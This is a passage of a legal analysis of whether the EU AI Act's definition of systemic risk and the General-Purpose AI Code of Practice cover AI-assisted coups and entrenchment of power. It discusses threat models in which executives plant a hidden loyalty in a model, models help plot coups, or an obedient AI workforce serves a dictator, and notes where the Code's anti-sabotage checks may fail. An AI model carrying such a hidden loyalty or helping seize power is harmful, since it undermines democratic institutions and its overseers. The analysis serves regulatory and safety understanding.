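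These limits apply whether a recital is used to narrow a rule or to widen it. The recital in the cheese case would have narrowed a rule, and by the same reasoning a provider cannot use the weapons and disinformation examples in recital 110 to narrow "public security" or "the society as a whole" in Article 3(65). Likewise, the recital's mention of "democratic processes" could not make an AI-assisted coup a systemic risk if the coup somehow lacked the significant impact on the Union market that the definition requires.

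Within those limits, recitals can matter a good deal, because a reading can be "clearly contrary" to the wording only if the wording is clear. Fennelly (1996), in *Legal Interpretation at the European Court of Justice*, described a court that looks beyond "plain words" to purpose and context to find what the lawmakers intended. Much of Article 3(65) is not plain. Recital 110 should therefore count for a lot where the article is vague, as it is about propagation, and where the recital only spells out the article's general terms, as "democratic processes" does for "the society as a whole". It offers almost no help with the market condition.

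### How "and" became "or"

Some of the definition's awkwardness comes from its drafting history. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, traced the category of systemic risk to proposals from the Commission and from Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, with elements borrowed from the Digital Services Act.

A Spanish draft of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defined systemic risk quite differently, as a risk that could seriously harm products, services, capital and society at large. Its examples were risks to "national security, public policy and public health". The definition did not include reach, which was a separate ground for classifying a model. A model came under the stricter rules if it had "a significant impact on the internal market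 due to its reach", and the draft presumed such an impact at 10,000 registered business users.

Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, no longer contained that route to classification, and the route's wording had moved into the definition of systemic risk. A systemic risk now had to affect the internal market significantly "due to its reach, and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The drafting was hasty and left in a point (b) that refers to itself. The move may explain why the market condition fits so badly, since the phrase was written to describe models, which can have millions of users, and a risk has no users.

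Parliament and Council reached their political agreement on 8 December. The Council of the EU text of 26 January 2024 still had "and with". The member states' ambassadors approved the final deal on 2 February, according to *EU to Adopt Sweeping Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But the version that Parliament adopted on 13 March, which the Council of the EU circulated afterwards, has "due to their reach, or due to" negative effects. The vote was 523 to 46 with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a summary of the adopted text. Somebody therefore changed the definition after the political agreement, at a stage when officials normally tidy up the language, and neither text gives a reason.

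| Text | Impact on the market | Harm to the listed interests |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Not part of the definition as such; reach is a separate way to classify a model | Required, with a different list that includes national security |
| 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024 | Required, and it must come from reach | Also required |
| 13 March 2024 and the final Act | Required, and it may come from reach or from harm | Required only where reach is not the cause |

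The change from "and" to "or" matters a great deal for power seizures. Under the January text, the plot by the general and six colonels who plan a coup using an ordinary subscription would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition, because any damage to the market would come from the coup itself and not from reach. Under the final text, market damage from the coup's harmful effects is enough to meet the market condition.

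The change also widened the definition without narrowing it anywhere. The old version required both a market impact caused by reach and harmful effects. Under the new version, a market impact caused by reach is enough, so any risk that met the old test also meets the new one.

A provider would probably fail if it argued that "or" was a slip and that the politicians had agreed on "and". Parliament voted for "or", the published Act contains it, and the French and German versions also treat reach and harmful effects as alternative causes. The change to "or" supports reading the definition to cover small groups of plotters because it is now law, but an unexplained edit is poor evidence that anyone intended that result.

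Although a coup is a classic threat to national security, the negotiators more likely dropped "national security" to avoid a clash with Article 2(3) than to exclude coups. Article 2(3) leaves the Member States' powers over national security alone. They replaced the term with "public security", and the same text of 6 December contained recital 110 in nearly its final form, including "democratic processes". In those eight days, the negotiators also widened the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The November draft covered risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it. The December text added risks from its *development*, which is when somebody would plant a hidden loyalty.

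### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, to object to a draft of the Code of Practice that made it optional to assess risks to democracy and to many fundamental rights. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the letter that day in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’*, and Meyer (2025) published the full text in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*.

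It had eight signatories. Brando Benifei had been a rapporteur, one of the members who steer a bill through Parliament, and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish minister, had represented the Council. The other six had been shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill on behalf of their political groups:

- Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, from the centre-right
- Petar Vitanov, from the centre-left
- Svenja Hahn, from the liberals
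- Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, from the Greens

The European Parliament (2023) report on the bill lists a second rapporteur, Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache. He did not sign, but that is weak evidence of what he thought.

The signatories wrote that risks to fundamental rights and democracy "are systemic risks" which providers must assess and mitigate, and that a voluntary approach "was never the intention" of their agreement. They worried about providers that adopt extreme political positions, facilitate foreign interference or election manipulation, or restrict the freedom of information. They did not mention coups, but a provider that makes its own model serve a political cause is doing something similar to planting a hidden loyalty. The signatories also warned of disruption to Europe's economy and democracy, and economic disruption is what the market condition requires.

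The signatories also argued that a model's capabilities and reach determine only whether the Act classifies it as posing systemic risk. Once a model is classified, they argued, its provider must assess any risks it may pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. By analogy with the Digital Services Act, they considered such risks inherently significant, with no need for "further narrowing on severity or significance". In a social media post quoted in DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025), Van Sparrentak likewise rejected "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria".

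If the signatories are right, the case that the definition covers power seizures is almost complete. A coup would harm several of the listed interests, so every frontier model provider would have to assess whether its model could contribute to one. Nobody would need to show an effect on the market or compare the model with an older one.

The opposing view is that a risk must meet every condition in Article 3(65) before a provider has to deal with it, and the Act's text favours this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess "systemic risks", and the Act's definition of that term applies its conditions to the risk. Kutterer read the deal this way in January 2024, well before the dispute over the Code, writing that the risk "must be specific to the high impact capabilities". The provider's right under Article 52(2) to argue that its model presents no systemic risks would also make little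 sense if classification alone settled whether it does. Article 56(2)(d) requires the measures in a code of practice to take account of the risks' "severity and probability", although this bears more on how much work a risk deserves than on whether it counts.

The letter also misquotes the definition by leaving out a crucial phrase. The signatories quote "significant due to their reach, or due to" negative effects, but in Article 3(65) the words "impact on the Union market" come straight after "significant". The omission turns a condition about the market into a statement that the risks are significant by nature. The signatories' appeal to what the negotiators had agreed is also awkward, because the January 2024 text still had "and with", which made it stricter than the final Act.

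The signatories are still right that a model's classification does not depend on proof of any particular harm. The definition also refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models" in the plural, so help with coups could arguably be assessed as a systemic risk of frontier models in general, without each provider having to prove it for its own model. But somebody still has to show that this kind of risk meets the conditions.

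A court would probably give the letter little weight. The signatories wrote it nine months after the Act was adopted, during a political fight over the Code, and there were only eight of them, compared with the 523 members of Parliament who voted for the Act. The Court of Justice is wary even of statements that lawmakers make while adopting a law. In *Antonissen* (1991), it refused to use a declaration in the Council's minutes to interpret a law because the law's wording did not refer to it.

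The signatories' complaint about the Code rests on the sound principle that a code cannot rewrite a law. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers used the same principle to argue that the same draft demanded too much, for example by requiring outside evaluators to assess a model before its release. He argued that the Code may only clarify the Act's obligations. Neither a code nor the signatories' letter can add conditions to Article 3(65) or remove them. The letter is better evidence for the more modest claim that negotiators from four political groups and the Council all saw harm to democracy as a systemic risk. Recital 110, which they had in front of them in December 2023, supports that claim.

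## What the Court of Justice means by public security

No court appears to have interpreted Article 3(65) yet, including the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the last word on what EU laws mean. Smith (2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*) knew of only two CJEU cases that directly invoked the AI Act as of May 2026. Both concern Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions that involve AI, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet. The courts will probably not rule on systemic risk until a provider challenges a fine or an order from the Commission.

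The best available guide is therefore how the Court has interpreted the same words in other laws. "Public security" has been a legal term in the European treaties since 1957, and lawmakers who reuse an established term usually expect judges to give it its established meaning. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) shows that EU lawmakers have knowingly borrowed this term before, quoting a recital from the EU's regulation on non-personal data that repeats the Court's definition almost word for word.

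### The definition, and a coup that meets it

The definition grew out of a dispute over Ireland's petrol supply. In the early 1980s Ireland made oil importers buy up to 35% of their supplies from the country's only refinery, which the state owned, at prices set by a minister. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Sir Gordon Slynn* (1984), Campus Oil and five other companies sued in the Irish High Court in September 1982. The CJEU accepted that a country's institutions, essential services and even the survival of its people depend on fuel, so securing a minimum supply was a matter of public security. A German case note, *Campus Oil Limited*, stresses that the Court relied on the existence of the state and not on economic considerations.

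The CJEU's *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010) extended the term well beyond oil, holding that it can cover organised drug dealing. Tsakouridis, a Greek citizen born in Germany in 1978, had spent most of his life there, apart from some seasons working on Rhodes. In 2007 a Stuttgart court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for dealing drugs as part of an organised group, and the regional authorities then moved to expel him. Under EU law, EU citizens who have lived in another Member State for ten years can be expelled only on "imperative grounds of public security". An administrative court ruled against the expulsion because it found that Tsakouridis did not threaten the existence of the state or its institutions.

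The appeal court asked the CJEU whether public security was that narrow. Yves Bot, an Advocate General (an independent adviser to the CJEU), proposed that it also covers serious threats to a fundamental interest of society. The judges held that organised drug dealing could qualify and left the decision on Tsakouridis to the German courts. The administrative court, Bot and the judges all accepted that public security covers threats to the state's institutions, which makes a coup a central case. The dispute was over what else it covers.

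In *Tsakouridis*, the CJEU repeated that public security covers a state's internal and external security. It also repeated that public security can be affected by a threat to "the functioning of the institutions and essential public services" and to the survival of the population, by a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to peace between nations, or by a risk to military interests.

Suppose that colonels in a Member State arrest the prime minister, put soldiers in the parliament building and take over the state broadcaster. The institutions have stopped functioning, because parliament cannot meet and ministers cannot give orders. Part of the army is disobeying the rest, which is a risk to military interests, and neighbouring governments have to decide whom to recognise. Hospitals and power stations may carry on as usual, but the Court's list gives examples, and a threat need not match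 all of them. A provider might object that the list joins institutions, public services and the survival of the population with "and". However, the Court accepted that drug gangs could threaten public security, even though they don't stop parliaments from meeting, because their trade could threaten "the calm and physical security of the population". The Court also required an exceptionally serious threat, but only because the expulsion rule contains the word "imperative", which doesn't appear in Article 3(65).

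Entrenchment fits the Court's concept of public security less well, because a constitutional court that the ruling party has filled with loyalists still hears cases and publishes judgments. *Campus Oil* and *Tsakouridis* don't go as far as saying that a court which always finds for the government has stopped functioning as a court, though one can argue that it has. In both cases, it was the authorities who invoked public security. Fundamental rights are a safer basis for covering entrenchment.

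### Where the comparison is weak

In most of these cases a government wants the Court to excuse it from the rules on free movement. The Court is wary because a government that stretches "public security" far enough can close its market to anyone. Huhta (2023), in *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*, found that in the energy sector the Court has read the defence more and more strictly since *Campus Oil*. Article 3(65) instead uses the term to name something that companies must help protect, so that reason for strictness doesn't apply. A provider facing a large fine would no doubt reply that it deserves a predictable definition. A coup meets even the strict definition, but the strictness would matter for something like riots.

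The expulsion cases require the person's own conduct to pose a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat", and they do not accept general prevention as a reason to act. Neither requirement carries over to the AI Act, because Article 3(65) covers effects that are merely foreseeable and a risk assessment is a form of general prevention. The expulsion cases also concern one country at a time. The European Court of Justice held in 2008 that a state restricting free movement must consider public security in its own territory and cannot rely only on another state's reasons. Article 55, by contrast, requires providers to assess risks "at Union level".

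The Court has at least used the definition outside free movement. The Dutch authorities detained J.N., an asylum seeker, under an EU directive. He had 21 convictions, mostly for theft, according to WiredGov's *CJEU* (2016), a copy of the Court's press release. A Dutch court asked whether the directive was compatible with the right to liberty, and the Court of Justice found nothing wrong with it, according to the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *J. N. v Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2016). In its reasoning, the Court repeated its definition of public security, including threats to the functioning of institutions, according to Judging the Charter, an online guide to the case law. *J.N.* is still about a state's power over an individual, so it only narrows the gap. But the directive's wording is "national security or public order", so the Court used its definition of public security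 to help explain a rule on national security.

### When a coup is also a matter of national security

Four years later, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), the Court distinguished national security from public security. Civil-liberties groups had challenged French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of all their users' communications and locations. The Court described national security as the state's interest in protecting its essential functions. This includes preventing activities that could badly destabilise a country's basic structures, and the Court lists constitutional and political structures first. Few activities, if any, fit that description better than a coup. The Court added that such threats differ in "nature and particular seriousness" from the general risk of disturbances to public security, and that they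 can justify greater intrusions on people's rights.

A provider could argue from this that a coup is too serious to be a threat to public security. Article 3(65) names only public security, and the negotiators had removed "national security" from an earlier draft. The Act also distinguishes the two terms elsewhere. Article 3(46) treats preventing threats to public security as part of law enforcement, which the Act regulates, while Article 2(3) exempts national security.

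The Court's reasoning suggests that a coup can threaten both national security and public security. In *La Quadrature*, the CJEU held that preventing serious attacks on public security can justify targeted data retention, and that safeguarding national security can justify it with even more reason. That follows only if the two belong on the same scale, with national security threats ranked as more serious. A coup that threatens national security would then also threaten public security. *Tsakouridis* also places threats to institutions within public security, and ordinary police investigate plots to overthrow a government as crimes.

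Vogiatzoglou also finds that the Court defines national security and public security by the same interests and types of threat. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, a national-security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a public-security threat is general and permanent. Vogiatzoglou doubts that anyone can apply this distinction when putting a product on the market. If a provider tries anyway, the risk that its model might someday help some unknown group of officers seize power is general and permanent, so it falls under public security. It becomes a national-security threat, and a matter for the intelligence service, once particular officers start meeting to plan a coup.

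Even if a court did put coups outside public security, the other interests on the list would still cover them.

### Whether Article 2(3) takes coups out of the Act

A provider has a more ambitious argument available, which is that coups are outside the Act altogether. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU AI Act's *Article 2* builds on this in three ways:

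- The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the Member States' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work.
- It does not apply to AI systems that someone sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".
- It does not apply to AI systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use their output exclusively for those purposes.

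Protecting the constitution from a coup is at the core of national security. If the Commission can fine a company for misjudging how far its model would help plotters in one Member State, it is, to some extent, overseeing that state's security. Governments have objected to smaller intrusions than this. In *La Quadrature*, nine of them told the CJEU that EU privacy law did not apply to data retention for national security, arguing that internal security is an essential function of the state and solely their responsibility.

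The wording of Article 2(3) also supports this side. The CJEU rejected the nine governments' argument partly because the directive before it excluded only "activities of the State", so it still covered the activities of private companies. The Court contrasted this with an older data protection directive, whose exclusion applied no matter who handled the data. Under that older directive, it had ruled in 2006 that EU data protection law did not cover airlines passing passenger records to a foreign government to fight terrorism. Article 2(3) uses the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" in each of its three paragraphs, which looks like a deliberate choice of the broader exclusion. Vogiatzoglou treats it as the Member States' answer to *La Quadrature* and thinks it arguably conflicts with the Court's case law. Some national judges side with the states. According to Turmo's *National Security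 Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, France's highest administrative court responded to *La Quadrature* by ruling that judges must review that judgment's standards against a national understanding of security.

However, "regardless of the type of entity" only widens the group that benefits from the exclusions, without changing what they exclude. The first paragraph protects the powers of Member States and the bodies to which they give security work. A company that tests its own model for coup planning is not doing a task for a ministry, and it takes no power away from one, since the intelligence service can still watch the colonels.

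The other two paragraphs mention only AI systems. Article 2 mentions models separately where it sets out whom the Act binds, and it uses the phrase "AI systems or AI models" in its exclusions for scientific research and for development before release. Since the drafters used that phrase twice in the same article, they probably left models out of paragraph 3 on purpose. Recital 24, which explains the exclusion, also begins with systems. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion further, because a general-purpose model that banks and schools also use does not serve national security alone. Vogiatzoglou points out that even a system built for intelligence agencies has to comply if the police use it too.

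The exclusions also depend on the purpose of the use. People who plot a coup threaten national security, which is different from using AI for national security purposes, even if they later claim that was their purpose.

The broad reading would also exclude far more than coups from the Act. The Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. If every danger that serious fell outside the Act, so would a terrorist's use of a model to make a biological weapon, a risk that every signatory to the Code of Practice must assess. The Court also held in *La Quadrature* that "the mere fact" that a national measure protects national security cannot make EU law inapplicable. The argument for applying EU law is stronger for the AI Act, because the Act is itself an EU law and regulates what companies put on the EU market.

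Article 2(3) therefore most likely exempts certain systems and their users, but leaves in place the provider's duty to assess the risk. Suppose a defence ministry licenses a frontier model and builds a tool on it that only plans troop movements. The tool is exempt, but the model's provider must still consider whether the model could help plotters, including plotters inside the ministry. However, the ministry can keep its use of the tool secret, and the Commission would have trouble demanding the details. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model built for one army and never offered to anyone else, because the text excludes only systems but such a model may never reach the market.

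Some doubt will remain until the Court rules. Even for surveillance, where there is far more case law, *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law "unclear and convoluted".

### The rights at stake, and whether elections are among them

The case law on fundamental rights is more useful for entrenchment, because it covers the small, legal-looking steps that fit poorly within the definition of public security. The table matches some typical steps with rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and with the Union's founding values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union.

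| What the rulers do | Charter right | Treaty value |
|---|---|---|
| Jail opponents without trial | Liberty and security (Article 6), fair trial (Article 47) | Freedom, rule of law |
| Monitor phones and messages | Private life (Article 7), personal data (Article 8) | Freedom |
| Close critical media | Expression and information (Article 11) | Democracy |
| Ban marches and rival parties | Assembly and association (Article 12) | Democracy |
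| Replace independent judges | Effective remedy and fair trial (Article 47) | Rule of law |
| Cancel a European Parliament election | Vote in European elections (Article 39) | Democracy |

The CJEU regularly deals with steps like these. Its *Monthly Case-Law Digest February 2026* (2026) lists under freedom of expression a case that the Commission brought against Hungary over the right to broadcast on a radio frequency. The *Monthly Case-Law Digest July 2026* (2026) places a judgment on judicial independence under "Values of the Union" and links it to Article 47 of the Charter. In *La Quadrature*, the CJEU noted that keeping everyone's communications data may deter people, including whistleblowers, from speaking freely. It also called free expression one of the essential foundations of a democratic society and one of the Article 2 values.

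Those values help interpret the vaguest phrase in Article 3(65), "the society as a whole", although the definition does not mention them. Article 2 describes a "society" in which pluralism, tolerance and justice, among other things, prevail, so a provider could reasonably start there to work out what harm to society as a whole might mean.

Whether suspending elections affects a fundamental right under the Charter depends on which elections are suspended. The Charter requires free and secret elections to the European Parliament, so cancelling those plainly affects a fundamental right. For local elections, Article 40 only entitles citizens of other Member States to vote on the same terms as nationals, and the terms would still be equal if the new rulers abolished local elections for everybody. The Charter has no article on national elections.

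But Article 3(65) refers to "fundamental rights" without limiting them to the Charter. As FRA's extracts from *J.N.* show, the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights are also general principles of EU law. The Convention's first protocol, which every Member State has ratified, requires free elections to the legislature at reasonable intervals. Suspending a national parliamentary election therefore counts as an effect on fundamental rights. Suspending a presidential election is a less certain case, because the protocol covers elections to the legislature. The argument would have to rely more on the mention of democracy in Article 1(1) of the Act, or on harm to society as a whole. In either case, silencing the people who object would affect other rights.

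An act can affect a Charter right without being a breach that somebody could take to court. A terrorist bombing affects the right to life, even though the terrorist isn't implementing EU law. A provider therefore can't dismiss the effect of a junta calling off an election by arguing that the Charter binds Member States only when they implement EU law.

Some election delays are compatible with the right to vote. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limit on a right if the limit is provided for by law, is proportionate and respects the essence of the right. Moving an election by six weeks because of a flood could meet those conditions, but postponing it until the government feels that the country is ready could not.

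## How the Code of Practice treats concentration of power

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) comes closer than the Act to naming power seizures. Appendix 1.1 of its Safety and Security chapter lists "concentration of power" among the examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon" when they look for systemic risks.

Appendix 1.4 lists the four *specified systemic risks*, which every signatory must treat as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is not among them, so a signatory must consider it but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

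### What a signatory has to do

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, signatories first compile a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", drawing on the examples in Appendix 1.1. They also take into account what they know about similar models, any incidents or near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. Then they analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. They include the four specified risks regardless of this analysis.

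"Draw upon" is loose enough that a signatory could argue it need only read the examples, not list every one. But a risk belongs on the list if it *could* stem from the model and *could* be systemic, and the provider of a frontier model would struggle to rule that out for concentration of power before doing any analysis. Omitting it would also be hard to explain to the AI Office, because Measure 7.3 requires signatories to describe how they identified risks of the types in Appendix 1.1. It is safer for a signatory to list concentration of power and then argue about whether it is systemic.

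If the signatory decides that it is, nearly all of the Code's duties apply in full. The company has to write scenarios in which its model contributes to a takeover, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. The Code suggests human uplift studies as one testing method. These measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. For coups, a company might ask retired officers to plan the takeover of an invented country, give half of them the model, and have experts mark the plans.

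The company then reports the risk both with its safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. In the earlier example of the plotting officers, the report would give their chance of success as 2% when the model refuses to help and 9% when it doesn't. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

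Even then, the Code is stricter about the specified risks. For these, signatories must define *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do, such as automating a cyberattack from start to finish. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Signatories must also forecast when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers.

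| Duty | Concentration of power | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the risk | Required | Required |
| Treat it as systemic | Only if the signatory's analysis finds that it is | Required |
| Write scenarios, test the model and estimate the risk | Only if systemic | Required |
| Define risk tiers | Only if systemic and suited to tiers | Required |
| Forecast when models will reach new tiers | Only if it has tiers | Required |

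### How much the phrase proves

The Code doesn't define "concentration of power", and the phrase could refer to market dominance. People who worry about AI and power often worry that a few companies will own the best models and charge everyone else for them. A provider could read the phrase that way and write about competition without mentioning coups.

The list offers only a little help in interpreting "concentration of power". Its examples include "economic security, and democratic processes" and, after a semicolon, risks "from concentration of power and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The harmful content listed alongside the phrase doesn't clarify its meaning, and the examples before the semicolon include both an economic and a political one.

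The purely economic reading is still weaker than the natural one, which covers both economic and political power. The drafters wrote "power", not "market power", and every example has to fall under one of five types of risk: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A takeover of the state fits several of these, while a monopoly easily fits only the last. Signatories also agree to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm when its meaning is in doubt. On that basis, it would be odd to include high prices but exclude a military takeover.

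A bigger weakness is that the same list of examples includes privacy, non-human welfare, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Models well behind the frontier can produce fake intimate images, so under the level reading that risk may well not be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A risk's inclusion on the list therefore shows that the drafters thought it might be systemic, but not that they had checked it against the definition.

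That check is in Appendix 1.2.1, which restates the three conditions of Article 3(65) as "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. A signatory can therefore argue for excluding coups on any grounds that the article allows.

The appendix even strengthens one of those arguments. It requires "said impact", meaning the impact on the market, to spread along the value chain. The German version of the Act does the same, whereas the French version requires the risk to spread. The impact test is harder for a small group of plotters to meet. But the drafters can hardly have meant to exclude every such group, because they listed biological attacks among the specified risks.

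The Code's wording cannot settle the question, because its glossary says the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation of terms defined in Article 3, including "systemic risk". The Code's phrase "said impact" will not help a provider if the Court of Justice prefers the French version, and its mention of concentration of power will not make power seizures a systemic risk if the Court finds that they don't meet the definition.

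The phrase does support foreseeability. Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and a company that has signed a document naming concentration of power cannot easily claim it was unforeseeable. The Code also commits signatories to the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete. To identify systemic risks, they have to extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. This requirement matters for dangers such as loyal robot armies, which depend on governments adopting AI more widely than they have so far.

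### Where the Code fits a power seizure closely

Other parts of Appendix 1 describe power seizures better than the phrase "concentration of power" does. Besides the essential characteristics, the appendix lists six "contributing" ones, which count towards a finding that a risk is systemic but are not required. One is *asymmetric impact*, where a few actors can cause harm out of proportion to their number, which comes close to describing a coup. Another is that the harm is hard or impossible to reverse, and entrenchment means removing people's ability to reverse it.

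The other contributing characteristics fit some cases and not others. Speed is characteristic of a coup, which can happen faster than anyone can respond, but entrenchment may take years. The risk from a hidden loyalty in widely used software grows with the model's reach, unlike the risk from a plot by seven officers. Most seizures of power can set off chain reactions, since a regime that controls the police can go on to violate many other rights.

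The last of the six characteristics is that the risk "increases with model capabilities" or may emerge at the frontier. Coup planning has this characteristic, but the drafting creates a small problem for the level reading. If growing with capabilities is only a contributing characteristic, then being "specific" to high-impact capabilities must require more than that. Hacker and colleagues can answer that their reading does require more, because the most advanced models must make the risk *significantly* larger.

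Appendix 1.3's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes model capabilities such as "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", manipulation, evading human oversight and controlling physical systems. The entry on planning adds to recital 110, which doesn't list help with strategy among its dangers. Another entry covers capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which would include the mass surveillance that an entrenched government might rely on.

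The appendix also lists behavioural tendencies, and the most relevant is *lawlessness*. A model is lawless if it acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. Suppose a president orders troops to arrest the members of the constitutional court. A human officer would normally have a duty to refuse, so a robot soldier that carries out the order is lawless in the Code's sense, even though it obeys its commander.

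Forethought's loyal workforce is dangerous because it is obedient, and most of the Code's other entries on model behaviour don't cover obedience. The specified risk of loss of control concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but a dictator with an obedient AI workforce still has that ability. The entry on "power-seeking" appears beside resistance to goal modification, so it seems to be about models that seek power for themselves.

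Some parts of a power seizure fall under the specified risks, which every signatory must assess whatever it decides about concentration of power. A cyberattack on a country's phone network would count as cyber offence. Harmful manipulation includes using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on "high-stakes decision-makers", and a garrison commander during a coup is surely one. But a company could test for both risks without finding out whether its model can produce a sound plan for seizing a capital city, or run a ministry after the civil servants have walked out.

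### Senior management as an insider threat

The Code's glossary defines *insider threats* as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to a company's sensitive resources. Its first example of such a person is "senior management", even though managers sign the Code on their companies' behalf. This matches Forethought's worry that the leaders of AI projects are the people best placed to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system.

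Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to protect a model's training against sabotage, including by checking the training data for signs of tampering. These checks might reveal an attempt to instil a hidden loyalty. Signatories must also limit how many people can access an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Other parts of the Code also place checks on managers. A supervisory body such as a board should oversee how the company handles systemic risk, and signatories agree not to retaliate against staff who report such risks to the authorities.

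These protections would work better against a rogue vice-president than against a chief executive who controls the board. The security measures address unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, but a chief executive can authorise much of what they would otherwise prevent. Each signatory also sets its own security goal. Data checks may miss a secret loyalty that someone creates by other means, such as rewarding the model during training for favouring a particular person. The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office which principles a model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions, but an executive who plants a secret loyalty will leave it out of that description.

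Still, the definition is evidence about scope. A provider can't easily argue that the Code was meant to cover only outsiders misusing a model, or that disloyal leadership is a matter for company law.

### How the phrase entered the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds, with comments from about a thousand stakeholders. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, listed six risks that signatories would treat as systemic. These included, in some form, all four of the risks specified later, along with large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Under the draft, signatories "may identify further systemic risks", taking into account harm to democratic processes or human agency, among other things. Concentration of power was not among the six, and signatories did not have to look beyond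 them.

That draft did contain some ideas that apply to power seizures, though these were later dropped. It classified risks by who drives them (with "state" and "group" among the options), by whether they are open or hidden, and by whether they arrive suddenly or gradually. A provider working through those options would have come across both coups and the slow capture of a state.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, cut the list to five by merging automated AI research into the loss of human oversight. Signatories now "commit to considering" other risks, including any with large-scale effects on democratic processes or public security. The draft also introduced asymmetric impact and lawlessness. Its summary of Article 3(65) listed only "significant impact" and omitted the Union market. That omission would have removed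 one of the main obstacles to covering coups, but the final text restored the reference to the market.

According to the second draft, the drafters chose their list by looking for risks that major international documents recognise, that a model's provider can assess, and that someone has already shown how to assess, at least partially. These are practical criteria, which concentration of power probably would not have easily met at the time. Its absence from the shorter list in the final Code is therefore only weak evidence that the drafters considered it legally outside the definition.

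The next version came out on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). It dropped discrimination, leaving the four risks that remain today. Everything else moved to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which listed democratic processes as an example but did not mention concentration of power either. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* still said that signatories "shall" select other systemic risks, but only those that were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

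The phrase therefore seems to have entered only in the final text of July 2025.

| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Other risks | Is concentration of power among the examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six | Signatories "may" identify them | No |
| December 2024 | Five | Signatories commit to considering them | No |
| March 2025 | Four | For "potential consideration", with a duty to select any that are foreseeable and specific | No |
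| July 2025 | Four | Signatories "will draw upon" the examples | Yes |

By the time the drafters named concentration of power, they had replaced "potential consideration" with "will draw upon", so it appears never to have been an optional item on the list. The definition of insider threats that mentions senior management is also new in the final text. The March draft's glossary had no entry for the term.

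The final chapter gives no reason for these changes. They followed many complaints about the March draft, including the letter from the Act's negotiators, and these complaints may well have prompted the drafters to widen the list. But the letter doesn't use the phrase, and nothing in the Code shows who proposed it.

### What legal force the Code has

The Code applies only to providers that sign it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as voluntary and not legally binding, but also as the default way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign. Its models are still subject to Article 55, but Meta has not committed to using the Code's list, which includes concentration of power.

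The Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55(2), only compliance with a harmonised European standard (a technical standard that the Commission has requested) gives a provider a presumption of conformity. If a signatory dismisses concentration of power in one careless paragraph, the AI Office could find that it has both failed to follow the Code and breached Article 55.

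All three drafts included a clause stating that gaps in the Code do not relieve providers of their responsibility for systemic risks. The final Safety and Security chapter has no such clause. The omission probably changes little, because the responsibility comes from the Act and a voluntary code could not remove it.

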